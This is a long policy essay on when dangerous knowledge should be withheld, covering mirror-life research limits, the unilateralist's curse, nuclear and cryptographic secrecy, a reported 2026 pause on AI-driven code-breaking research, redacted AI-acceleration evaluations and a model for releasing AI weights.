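Mirror-image molecules offer considerable benefits that don't require creating mirror life. They last longer in the body than ordinary molecules and provoke only a mild immune response. Zhu reports that dozens are already in development as treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases. He also mentions calorie-free sweeteners, long-lasting data storage in DNA, and enzymes that could break down plastic waste.

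The benefits of a living mirror bacterium are more speculative. It could make mirror molecules, or perhaps treat patients from inside the body. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) considers a hypothetical mirror microbe that would absorb carbon dioxide. Adamala and colleagues argue that people can make the molecules in other ways and that living treatments also have alternatives. They conclude that the benefits do not justify the risk. That seems right on present evidence, and few of their critics have argued for building the organism now.

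Zhu has joined more than a dozen researchers who are drawing up ethical limits and have committed to preventing the creation of harmful organisms, mirror-image or not. He mainly objects to restrictions on today's molecular research. In *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Makin quotes the biochemist Andrew Ellington, who compared the proposed limits to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. The comparison is a good argument against banning mirror chemistry, since a ban would sacrifice many uses to prevent one. It is a weak argument against banning mirror organisms, because the chemistry could continue without them and because societies can recover from cybercrime but perhaps not from mirror life.

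Some dissenters have a commercial interest in the outcome. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, as saying "we should not restrict research too early". David Van Valen, whose company develops mirror-image therapies, thinks most of the concerns are overblown, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. But Sebastian Oehm, who has a similar interest, signed the warning. A clear ban on mirror organisms might even help such companies by reassuring the public about mirror-image molecules.

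### Which earlier steps to stop

A ban on only the finished mirror bacterium would take effect late, when many laboratories might already hold every component and a single careless or malicious team could complete the work. Adamala and colleagues therefore want funders to refuse any project aimed at making a mirror bacterium. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and they suggest monitoring purchases of some mirror-image materials. They want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes, and they think most research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

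Two of the scientists who signed the warning later called it strong but incomplete. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues point out that readers could take it to permit everything short of the last easy step, or to forbid anything that might someday help create mirror life, including much of biochemistry. They want stopping points where society can reassess the risks and benefits before research goes further.

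They think a good stopping point has to be easy to recognise and matter to people. They cite the distinction in human gene editing between changing a patient's cells and making changes that descendants inherit. A rule that allowed editing only for "serious" diseases would be weaker, because people disagree about which diseases are serious. The line at inherited changes did not stop He Jiankui, but it was clear enough that other scientists knew at once he had crossed it.

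Much of the argument about mirror life concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Devaraj and colleagues suggest making a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now. A cell needs a ribosome, and nobody could make one unknowingly. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that Ellington also suggested a mirror ribosome might be a red line, at the Academies' September 2025 workshop. Other participants thought large technical obstacles might remain after that point, or that it was too early to choose precautions.

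This line would rule out a simplified mirror ribosome, which Zhu's group has been trying to make since 2016 because it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. He proposes a different checkpoint, when scientists first assemble biological parts into an ordinary cell that can reproduce. He argues that making a mirror version would still be much harder, so governments would have time to write better-informed rules.

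Zhu's plan would interfere less with current research, but it depends on his forecast. If the mirror version followed quickly, the rules would come too late. Drawing the line at the mirror ribosome leaves more room for error, and Zhu says his group is still years from making one, so a pause at that point would stop little work today. It might discourage funders from supporting projects that could be paused. Promising a prompt review, with permission to continue if the risk looked small, would make them less reluctant.

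Public bodies have mostly chosen softer measures so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The US policy bans federal money for "creation of mirror organisms" but does not mention a mirror ribosome or genome, so agencies will have to decide at what stage of research the ban begins.

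Voluntary restraint may be enough for now. Two signatories of the warning wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Stopping was fairly easy because nobody was close to success and no company depended on the research. As with human cloning, restraint would be harder to maintain if mirror bacteria became cheap or profitable to make.

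### Could research ever lift the ban?

Most supporters of the ban would accept mirror life if research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Adamala and colleagues say that none of the risk research they propose requires mirror bacteria. Scientists can, for instance, expose immune cells to mirror molecules or develop ways to detect mirror organisms. But the National Academies say that testing whether a mirror organism would resist natural threats would require a working mirror system.

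Both claims can be true. Tests on separate molecules can show that one step in the argument is weaker than people feared, and if enough steps failed, the danger would look remote. But a living mirror cell may behave differently from its parts, and it could evolve. The only conclusive test might be to make one and expose other organisms to it, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

Jonas's objection applies fully to mirror bacteria. For most pathogens, safer experiments give a good enough answer, and people at Asilomar could start with weakened organisms and learn from mistakes. With mirror bacteria, researchers might be unable to get the last part of the answer without taking the risk. The ban could then become permanent in practice even if mirror bacteria were harmless. That loss would be modest if mirror molecules still provided most of the benefits.

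### How to warn people without helping them

Anyone who publicly warns of a new danger also alerts people who might want to cause it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The problem is especially awkward with mirror life, because a builder could learn which steps matter from a list of the steps that regulators should block. Earlier warnings about biological weapons encouraged Japan and Al-Qaeda to pursue them. Adamala and colleagues nevertheless published their article with a technical report of about 300 pages.

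The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had better reasons to publish than Szilard would have had in Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs. The idea was already public. Louis Pasteur proposed a mirror-image living world in 1860, and scientists had discussed the dangers of mirror organisms for more than 30 years. Nobody could soon use the warning to build a mirror bacterium, since even the best laboratories lacked the means. The people most likely to make one were well-meaning researchers who didn't know about the danger, and keeping it secret would have given them no reason to stop. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* argues that an early warning makes sense when the possible harm is this large, because it gives people time to change course.

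The length of the technical report is harder to justify on these grounds. A short warning might have been enough to make researchers pause, but specialists would have had less reason to believe it and no way to check it. The dissenters could question the claims about predators and immunity because the evidence was public. If the details had stayed secret, scientists would have had to give up a line of research without seeing the evidence against it.

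This balance will shift as the technology improves, as it did with the smallpox genome. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to discuss the danger. One sensible rule would be to keep explaining publicly why people should not make mirror bacteria, but to share new findings about how to make them, or which kinds would spread best, only with those who need them to prevent harm. A ban on building mirror bacteria would then depend on withholding some knowledge.

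## Who decides what is withheld?

If new findings about mirror bacteria should go only to people who need them, somebody has to choose those people. It could be the scientist who made the discovery, a journal, a committee, a company or a government, each with different knowledge and interests. The number who can act alone also matters, because if 20 laboratories share a secret, any one of them can reveal it.

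### The most optimistic judge

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In this example of the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone.

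Suppose 20 groups know a method that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each group judges carefully, honestly and independently, and has only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent.

Fewer people will misjudge publication the more harmful it would be, but the chance that at least one of them publishes still rises with the number of people deciding. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that each judge estimates the value of publishing with a random error. If the true value is below zero by the size of a typical error, a single judge publishes about 16 per cent of the time. With four judges, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

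Both calculations assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. If all 20 groups relied on the same faulty study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would stay near 5 per cent. Real groups are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same journals but have different evidence and temperaments.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a decision. If each of 20 reviewers had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing a method that would save many lives, the method would have a 64 per cent chance of never being published. A committee that requires unanimity can therefore be as unreliable as a field in which anyone may publish.

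### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good should be less willing to take a step alone if they know that others could also take it. How much less depends on how many others there are. If a single group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly publishing, 20 groups would together pose the same risk only if each wrongly published about one time in 390.

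People can follow the principle in several ways. They can share their evidence, though this may spread the secret. They can also consider when their own decision would matter. A scientist's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has chosen silence, so the scientist should ask whether publishing would still seem safe if all the others thought it too dangerous. Or they can accept a rule, such as an existing law or a majority vote, while still thinking it gave the wrong answer, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

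If each of the 20 groups could publish only when at least one other had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 64 to 26 per cent. Requiring three groups to agree would bring it below 8 per cent.

Conformity may protect a mistaken consensus. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed how badly the war was going. Most people with access presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so the principle seems to imply that Ellsberg should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether following the principle in the past would have done more good than harm, because mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this admission.

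They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, such as the grazier who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They add that scholars may once have deferred too much to authority, which the curse happened to offset, whereas scientists today win prizes for being original and first.

The worry is strongest for typical bold ideas in science, where people could recover from a maverick's mistake. It is much weaker for a method of making a germ that could cause a pandemic.

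Ellsberg's case also shows how much it matters which group people defer to. Everyone able to leak the papers had a security clearance, and the public, whose sons were fighting the war, had no say. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone a decision affects. They also note that a vote limited to those able to act may favour acting, because people who thought an invention harmful may never have learned how to make it.

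### Scientists, journals and committees

The scientist who makes a discovery usually understands it best and can act before anyone else has heard of it. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first told nobody. After the war began, he decided that Germany might be working on a bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors say that this started Britain's bomb project, though historians usually give more credit to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. Rotblat made the decision alone, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Scientists also have a personal stake in the choice, because publishing brings them recognition and keeping quiet gives them an advantage over rivals.

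Journal editors have less of a stake in a result than the scientist who produced it, and they can consult people the scientist doesn't know. In 2003, after critics complained about the mousepox paper and another in which researchers made poliovirus from its genetic sequence, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for material that people could easily misuse. But editors don't see the work until it is finished. They also have little power over authors who are willing to post their papers online instead.

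A committee can combine several kinds of expertise and prevent a single optimist from deciding alone. The US board that reviewed the bird flu papers had both advantages, but it reversed its advice and split over one of the papers. Its members had seen much the same evidence, so the result depended partly on who sat on the board. The 1974 pause on some DNA experiments avoided part of this difficulty because the people who could do the experiments agreed to it themselves. Such agreement is easier in a small field whose members know one another.

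Companies now make the kinds of discoveries that once came mostly from universities and government laboratories. They can keep secrets fairly well, because they control their employees' access to computers and documents. But they answer to their owners, and commercial interests can favour either disclosure or silence, since a striking discovery advertises a company's products and an embarrassing one may drive customers away. A company also cannot stop a rival from making the same discovery.

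Only a state can compel everyone within its borders to keep quiet. That power may end the unilateralist's curse inside the country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse can reappear between countries, because the government with the most favorable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it.

### Secret from birth

The strictest American secrecy law concerns nuclear weapons. Government information usually becomes secret only when an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, almost all information about designing and making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". On its face, the rule covers even an idea that a private citizen works out from library books.

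The government tested the rule in 1979, when it asked a federal court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the mechanism together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

American courts hardly ever forbid publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block publication of Ellsberg's papers. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted an injunction in March 1979. He reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could restore its freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war that nobody could reverse. Lewis and colleagues later argued for caution about biological discoveries on similar grounds.

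The injunction did not keep the information secret. By going to court, the government had in effect confirmed that Morland was on the right track. Scientists who supported the magazine pointed out that encyclopaedia articles already contained important clues, and an investigator found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied bombs as a hobby, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government may enforce the "born secret" rule against a private citizen who used public sources.

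Officials had controlled one publisher, but anyone else who could work out the secret could still reveal it. The failure seems to have done little harm, since there is no good public evidence that the article enabled any country to build a hydrogen bomb. That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding that building a bomb takes much more than a design. Such a law may be more valuable where an attacker needs little beyond the written method, but it may be just as hard to enforce.

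### Treating ciphers as weapons

Governments once dominated cryptography too. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976.

The following year, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at a coming conference might break the law on exporting weapons, which covered encryption. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford University's lawyers, because the university thought it could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the government ordered two inventors, one of them a professor, to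 keep their encryption devices secret, then withdrew the orders after protests. In the early 1980s the government settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them.

By the 1990s, ordinary businesses wanted encryption. American companies could sell strong products at home, but export limits usually required them to sell weaker ones abroad. Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Some judges ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and the government abandoned most of the export limits in 2000.

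The government had also tried to build its own access into encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recounts that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip and that the administration eventually gave up the proposal. The flaw let people use the chip's encryption while evading the government's access.

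The export rules did lasting damage. Many programs kept supporting the weak foreign versions long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern websites into using them.

Governments can also use secret expertise to improve security, though outsiders may not know whether they are strengthening it or weakening it. When IBM designed a national encryption standard in the 1970s, its researchers discovered a powerful method of attack and made the cipher resistant to it. At the NSA's request they kept the method secret, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, and in 1998 a campaign group built a machine that could find a key of that length in less than three days. Castro describes a worse case, in which the NSA secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys in order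 to weaken it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed this, and the US standards agency later withdrew the standard.

This record is good reason to distrust the NSA as the only judge of what the public may know about ciphers. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone can withhold an attack, because the old controls were mostly meant to stop the spread of tools that millions of honest people wanted. An attack that only a few laboratories have found is easier to contain, at least for a while.

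### The discoveries of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now know of such attacks. In their joint statement, they say they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They are also strengthening safeguards on the models they sell and those they use internally, so that the models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. The companies say the new post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, and they plan to move all their own systems to the standards by mid-2027.

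Much of the rest of the story comes from unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that protects encrypted messages. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

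Reuters gave more detail on 6 December, in a story that Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Google's had almost stopped in November. One of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Anthropic published its lattice results at the end of November, but it may have finished that work before the pause.

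The same two sources said that the NSA was considering three kinds of restriction:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptographic work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. Other outlets soon repeated the story, but that adds no evidence for it. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, says that her publication had not verified it. The earlier reports of pauses, in *The Information* and *The New York Times*, offer more support, though some of the same people may have spoken to several reporters.

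On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The denial does not by itself contradict the other accounts, because a pause limited to code-breaking would leave most AI research untouched. The agency's interest in the companies' models is public. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling a conference in August, "We want access to all the models".

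OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

A government has some advantages over a company in deciding what to withhold. Ciphers protect military communications, hospitals and banks, and a company has neither the authority nor the information to weigh all those interests. A government can also warn every agency at once. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, and calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". But the NSA's own interest in the decision can be a reason to let someone else make it. The agency also reads foreign messages, so an unpublished weakness in a cipher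 is useful to it for as long as its targets keep using that cipher.

### What the critics fear

Critics mainly object that the United States cannot stop other countries from doing the research. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts expect controls to hurt national security. Goldwasser makes the same argument about adversaries, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement, which does not mention a pause.

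One of Reuters' anonymous sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a long pause could use up most of the lead that makes secrecy worthwhile. The other source said some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and would then have to get exemptions for them or give the work to Americans.

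Castro argues that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed by making weaknesses harder to find. He works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, so his opposition to new rules is unsurprising. His argument still needs an answer, which differs for each of the reported proposals.

Giving a government agency the first look at a software weakness would be the easiest arrangement to justify, provided the agency had to warn defenders by a fixed date. Without a deadline, it could keep the weakness secret for its own use. By most accounts, the NSA knew for years about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying. Somebody stole the agency's attack program, and a group published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.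 Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many hospitals had not installed it.

Clearances would do more harm, because they would limit who may investigate as well as who learns the answer. They would also reduce the number of people able to catch a mistake, such as the bug in Yilei Chen's paper. Limits on customers fall in between. They hinder honest researchers as well as attackers, but companies could make exceptions for people they have vetted.

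A pause would be most damaging if it covered the new standards. The NSA wants everyone to adopt them quickly, but the lattice cryptography behind several of them is newer than the mathematics it replaces. As many experts as possible should attack those standards now, while changing them is still fairly easy, as it was with HAWK. Research into the old ciphers is less urgent for defenders, who already know to abandon them.

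Defenders don't know exactly which encryption systems to abandon first, however. Tsai quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the wording of the official notices that the most common elliptic-curve ciphers are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might be acceptable for a short time. A company that must choose which system to replace first is relying on an outsider's guess about what a few companies and officials already know. If the guess is right, attackers can read it too, so withholding the details from defenders may have gained little.

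### Checking the people who keep secrets

People who keep a secret may also be wrong about why it matters, or have something else to hide. In 1948 an American military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. One engineer's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment but described failures to maintain the aircraft properly.

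Other motives can be financial. The December warning about encryption sharply cut the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, so anyone who knew beforehand could have made money by selling. A company can also attract attention by announcing a discovery that nobody is allowed to examine. None of this suggests that anyone behaved improperly in 2026, but outsiders would need a record of who knew what, and when, to rule out misconduct.

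Part of Britain's GCHQ confirmed the withheld discovery, which makes a simple mistake in the mathematics unlikely. But GCHQ also reads foreign messages and works closely with the NSA, so its confirmation is weaker evidence that the public should have to wait.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for AI safety research that would suit other fields too. Navaie accepts that researchers must sometimes withhold results but warns that, without rules, this exception could become a cover for "selective opacity". In a small pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. He chose and classified the papers alone, so the result is only a rough guide, but researchers have little reason to trust withheld claims in a field where published ones are seldom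 checked.

Under Navaie's plan, a committee would review each decision to withhold information. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the project, and at least one outside expert. The committee would have to write down who could misuse the result and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether removing some details would be enough, how much to release, and when to reconsider. If any of these answers was missing, the committee should reject the restriction.

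The committee could choose among full publication, publication with details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. It would publish a short notice listing its members, the kind of material it had withheld, and when it would review the decision. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would hear the challenge. For results that a developer uses to justify releasing an AI system, Navaie wants a permanent body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

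Anthropic and OpenAI gave some reasons for their silence about the December discoveries, but they set no date for reconsidering it and named no independent reviewer. Doing both would have improved their handling of the discoveries without helping an attacker.

The plan has weaknesses. The lead researcher, who may want the credit or fear the embarrassment, has a vote on a committee that could have only three members. Companies may sometimes use their own safety staff instead of the outside expert. A public notice can also be a clue, as the missing physics papers were for Georgy Flerov, unless committees issue such notices routinely.

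A harder problem is that each laboratory would have its own committee. If 20 laboratories made the same discovery, and each committee had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one released it would again be 64 per cent. The committees would need a confidential way to learn that others had already decided to withhold the same result, and laboratories in rival countries would have to trust it enough to use it.

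## Keeping back knowledge about AI, and from AI

Companies that develop AI can withhold research findings that would help others build stronger systems, or a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. They can also leave hazardous material out of the text a model is trained on, so that the model is less able to provide it to users. This withholds knowledge from the model, and only indirectly from its users, who can still find the material elsewhere.

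### From GPT-2 to trade secrets

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company published a paper and a small version, but held back the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained on roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement by Commey's count, and said that month that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

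Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and GPT-2 does look harmless now. The delay gave researchers some time to study how people used the smaller versions. But OpenAI had already explained broadly how it built the model, so the only obstacle for imitators was the cost of training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that worries about losing control of very capable AI, had gone further in November 2018, announcing that it would keep its research private by default. It would publish a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI feared that a better understanding of how to direct a powerful AI system might also help people build one. It also expected its researchers to think more freely if they did not have to ask at every step whether an idea was safe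 to share.

Two years later MIRI's leaders said that this research had largely failed. As Merton would have predicted, outsiders could not see what MIRI had tried, so they could not learn from the failure or tell whether the secrecy had prevented any harm.

The leading AI companies now keep many of their training methods secret, and they would have commercial reasons to do so even if nobody worried about safety. So when a company withholds something and cites safety, it is hard to tell whether safety is the real reason.

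### Evidence that could help a rival

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR's staff into the company to study how much AI was speeding up its research. They stayed for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

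METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers can still examine the trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR estimates that these have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue, which matters more for safety than how fast progress was over the past year.

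Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A rival can learn what to try next from a measurement of which training change helped most, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should not want to speed up the rest of the industry. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes what others lose when companies keep such evidence private. Cotra works at METR and wrote it six weeks before METR's assessment came out. Rival companies lose a way to learn about safety, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, and what they publish is rarely detailed enough to copy. Independent scientists can contribute little to safety standards, although they would suffer in a catastrophe and gain less than company employees do from moving fast. Nobody can tell whether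 an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company.

The last problem applies to METR itself. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed all this and had a colleague without the conflict review the team member's work. That is reassuring, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

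An earlier document shows more clearly what redaction can hide. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

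Publicly admitting that uncertainty would not have taught a rival how to train anything. The risk of helping competitors can justify withholding a method or a detailed measurement, but it is a poor reason to state a conclusion more firmly than the evidence supports.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne pointed out that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that will read it in private.

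Byrne is right about that. Members of Parliament do not train AI models, so as reviewers they have no use for the secret. But they might leak it, and they would need expert help because, METR warns, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a few advisers read the report at its offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but wants the US Congress to see the complete version.

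### Whom restricted weights delay

The dispute over withholding model weights is about how long different people have to wait for something equally good. Commey defines this precisely in a model where a laboratory already has a dual-use AI system and three groups want it: sophisticated attackers such as hostile states, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

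If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a competitor's system. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having no substitute after t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>.

Release helps a group only if the group would otherwise have had no substitute. If the system is worth q to a group that finds substitutes at a yearly rate of λ, release adds q × e<sup>−λt</sup> on average at time t. In Commey's main example, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they would wait on average about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, release would add 0.39q for the attackers and 0.50q for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute, would gain almost all of q.

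The head start that restriction gives sophisticated attackers may be small. Commey calculates each group's total time with the system, giving later years less weight, as λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ is the yearly discount rate. With the rates above and Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the attackers' total is larger by the equivalent of about two months.

Commey first asks how much worse release would be than restriction if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute for the system. Dividing that loss by all the harm these attackers would do if they had the system from the start gives θ. In a simplified version of the model, release is better overall once the rate at which attackers find substitutes exceeds ρθ / (1 − θ). If θ is 0.5, their average wait for a substitute must be under 2.9 years for release to be better. If θ is 0.8, the wait must be under about 8.6 months. If θ is 1 or more,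 release is never better, however quickly attackers find substitutes.

Commey also works out how often giving selected defenders the system first would help. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a yearly rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release is μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>). In the main example, where μ is 2.5, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. With slow defenders (μ of 0.5) and fast attackers (λ of 4), it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and a longer head start would hardly help.

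Commey then compared four policies in a fuller model, using one main example and 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

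Commey chose the assumptions for illustration, so the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the range of assumptions was narrower, and in 32.3 per cent when it was wider. Nobody has measured how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes. The harm from an irreversible disaster is also an input to the model. If that harm is large enough, θ exceeds 1 and restriction is the best option, so the model cannot show whether to release a system that might help cause a pandemic.

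### How far open models lag

Restricting one model delays people only until someone publishes a comparable one. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. By that estimate, the best open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found a gap of about three months on general benchmarks.

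A company that keeps its weights private while selling access can therefore expect to delay the spread of a similar capability by three to seven months. That may be too little time to protect even software, since a patch can take more than six months to reach most business machines. A company gains more time if it also keeps the model off the market, because others then cannot train their own models on its answers.

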